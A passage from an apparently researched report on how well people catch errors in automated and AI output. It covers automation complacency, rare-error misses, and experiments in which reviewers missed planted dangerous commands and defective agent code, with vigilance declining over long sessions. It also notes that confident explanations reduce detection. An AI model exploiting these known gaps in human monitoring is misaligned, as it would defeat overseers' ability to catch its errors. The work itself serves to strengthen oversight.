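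The size of the error mattered too. Nobody could believe that a customer was owed $81 trillion, and Knight's positions were far beyond its limit. A shortfall of a few thousand pounds in a branch could easily have been theft or a counting mistake. The Post Office needed to compare branches to tell these explanations apart, but tended to treat each shortfall as a separate case. Many subpostmasters later said staff had told them nobody else was having problems. Equifax similarly missed patterns by treating repeated complaints about the same entry as new disputes.

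Four famous cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The three errors that were discovered quickly all involved enormous sums and put the company's own money at risk. These cases therefore cannot show whether a bank would have believed an outsider who reported a small error that cost the bank nothing.

A company could test how it handles such reports by planting a small error in a few customers' or branches' accounts, with a plan to correct it before it does harm. It could then count how many of the resulting complaints lead staff to check the software, and how many end with staff telling the person that they must have made the mistake.

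## People as detectors: reviewers and users

Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, and two handled Citigroup's $81 trillion credit before a third noticed its effect on the bank's balances. An approver usually sees a finished item with nothing to compare it with, has other work waiting, and has already approved many similar items that were fine. Psychologists studied how such conditions affect attention long before anyone used language models.

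### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to operate a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and switched between a low and a high share every ten minutes for others.

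After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with steady reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. It disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently with either routine. Competition for attention was therefore part of the cause, and people who approve an agent's output usually have other work to do. Steady reliability could be high or low, so this comparison alone does not show that people monitor more reliable automation less closely.

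*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports complacency in both experts and beginners and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions also fail to prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. But using an imperfect aid does not impair detection in every task. In one simulation of air traffic control, people were no less efficient at detecting conflicts with an aid that occasionally failed than with no aid.

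Rare errors are a separate problem. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images miss a target more often when it rarely appears. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that searchers demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop looking sooner when they don't find one.

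The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. They also seemed to respond to how often each particular item appeared, so a reviewer who sees mistakes every day could still miss a kind that turns up once a year.

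In laboratory search tasks, people miss some targets because they answer too quickly, and they catch these misses if they can correct their last response. A short delay before an approval takes effect might let reviewers correct hasty approvals in the same way.

### Errors planted in AI output

People also miss many errors in work that AI did not produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials that tested whether scientific peer reviewers could find planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training helped modestly. Some missed errors that seem to result from misplaced trust in a machine may instead be missed because errors are hard to find by reading.

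In several recent experiments, researchers planted errors in the work of language models and agents. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered a defective program that passed the supplied checks.

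Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one AI explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people refused permission for agent actions that went too far.

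| Experiment | Error to notice | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous command | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Defect that passes the checks | 39% (noticed and fixed) |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Action that goes too far | 33–60%, depending on the permission system |
| *EduPanel* | Wrong rating of a video | 44% |
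| Park and colleagues | Missing step in the reasoning | 39% |
| Park and colleagues | Contradiction | 69% |
| Park and colleagues | Invented detail | 66% |

People probably caught some of the errors by luck, since they also flagged work that was correct. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the correct ratings, and Park and colleagues' readers reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

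The highest detection rates come from readers whom researchers asked directly whether there was an error. Anthropic's testers were busy with another task, which is closer to how people normally approve commands, but a bad command could not damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier.

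That classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116. People caught 143 commands, but only six of those were among the classifier's misses. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. As a second check, people therefore added even less than their 14% catch rate suggests.

Large errors are easier to see. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. Omissions are hard to see because the reader has to know what should have been there. Kaynar and colleagues' agents also had trouble noticing when a tool returned only part of the data.

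People who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study went beyond the required checks, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's program added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

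In 35 of the tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which approvals need a second look.

### Time pressure, fluent explanations and earlier successes

Participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) had about twenty minutes to work with AI answers about research papers, and more than half said the time limit had kept them from engaging with the sources. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect rather than checking more carefully.

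Time pressure can make the errors people adopt from wrong advice larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was much the same with and without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. The experts also corrected 29 wrong judgements because of the AI.

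*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

A fluent explanation can make an error harder to notice. Park and colleagues varied the tone of explanations and found that confident wording cut the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. This estimate includes explanations that had no errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

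Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from news articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. Some people had the full article, some had the three most relevant passages, and some had an AI-written explanation. People with the explanation worked quickly but detected fewer errors. The prompt had told the model to justify the extracted fact, even when it was wrong. Explanations might do less harm if the model also looked for contrary evidence.

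A description of the agent's steps can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of an agent that searches the web. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

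A run of correct outputs also seems to reduce attention. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain some of the drop, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task since the failure. The evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second group. The overall totals also imply one more fix after a visible failure than these two groups contain, and if it belongs to the second group, that group's rate doubles. Overall, people fixed about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure as after one.

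### What people approve in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. If 1% of the commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They can compare a plan with what they want the agent to achieve, which makes it easier to judge than a single command. But plans also appear less often than single commands and give users a chance to change their minds, so the 39% is not a rate of detected errors.

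As people gain experience with agents, they often stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data from February 2026, in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps routinely and step in when something looks wrong. The data do not show how many errors they missed, so it is unknown whether they catch more this way.

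### Why users find errors that reviewers miss

These catch rates seem to conflict with how often users discover failures. A human reader noticed about 70% of the incidents in Wu's system, and people reported 38% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services.

But these shares do not mean that a user is more likely than a reviewer to notice a given error. Users never see the errors that reviewers stop, and there may be thousands of users. Suppose a fault affects 5,000 people, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is more than 99%. A reviewer with a 40% chance of catching the fault is 400 times as likely to notice it as any one user, but will probably miss it. Users lose the advantage of numbers when an error affects only one person, such as a wrong amount in one customer's account.

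A common explanation is that users know things the reviewer does not, and suffer when the output is wrong. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives some support for the first part. It recorded who corrected errors in three experiments at an X-ray facility. Of all corrections, 8–18% were the human catching another team member's error, and 18–25% were the lead agent doing so. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human used knowledge from outside the agents' records to check whether the results made physical sense.

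Skill also helped participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The same explanation fits Advani's telecom customers, who could see whether their phones worked.

Users don't always notice an agent's assumption, even when they know whether it is true. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks was to compare the prices of daily and annual tickets to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the user did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

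Nobody in that study was going to pay for the tickets, which might explain why the rest did not look more closely. Most of the evidence that consequences improve detection is similarly indirect. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they checked less because the tasks felt unimportant, but the researchers did not vary the stakes. Consequences can also discourage people from reporting an error, as when Revlon's lenders kept money that Citibank had sent by mistake.

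It is therefore plausible, and partly supported by evidence, that independent knowledge helps people notice errors, but the effect of facing consequences for missed errors is largely untested. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving all reviewers the same outputs with planted errors. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would also receive the source documents, and half of each group would lose part of their pay for every error they missed.

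### Ways to help people notice sooner

Planting known errors among the items could keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 items a day, adding 20 planted errors raises the share of wrong items to about 2% and gives reviewers only 2% more to read. Planting errors also lets a company measure the reviewers' catch rate, which it needs to estimate how long real errors will go unnoticed.

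The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies planted errors in a working team's queue for months. People in the flight simulator stayed more alert when the automation kept changing, and players of the search game found common items far more often than rare ones. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could also explain the rise.

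The choice of planted errors matters because the game's players responded to how often each particular item appeared. If a company plants only wrong currencies, reviewers may become better at spotting those but no better at noticing a missing refund. If reviewers miss a planted error, the company also has to remove it before a later step uses it.

**Showing the source beside the claim** is better supported by evidence. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people shown the three most relevant passages judged the answers about as accurately as people shown the full article, and faster. The full text may be safer for complex answers, because the needed context can lie outside the selected passages. In the yen invoice example, an image of the original total and page header beside the extracted amount would have given an approver the missing evidence.

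A link to the source is weaker because people have to open it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. With one of them, people clicked links in 20% of cases when the AI was wrong and 12% when it was right. The display drew some attention to the errors, but people still didn't click in most cases.

Making problems easier to report should help if effort is what stops people from reporting them. The experiment with 2,784 people supports this, but it measured corrections to data labels, not complaints about a product. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, which shows that reports can be valuable but not that an easier form would produce more of them. None of the experiments above compared reporting methods. A useful form would automatically attach the output, the time and the software version, since a user who notices a problem is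 unlikely to know which version produced it.

Grouping complaints by recent change could reveal a fault that causes few complaints. Suppose 10,000 users normally send 100 complaints a week, and a faulty new version reaches 300 of them. If the fault causes 15 extra complaints that week, the total of 115 is within normal variation. Among the 300 users with the new version, however, complaints rise from about three to 18.

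Anthropic took weeks to interpret complaints about Claude, which suggests that grouping complaints this way could save time, but that case did not test it. Grouping also produces false alarms, because a company that makes many changes will see some clusters of complaints by chance. Comparing users with and without a change would be fairer if the company first released it to a random group, since the two groups would otherwise differ in ways that affect how often they complain. Even then, complaints would reveal only the faults that users can notice.
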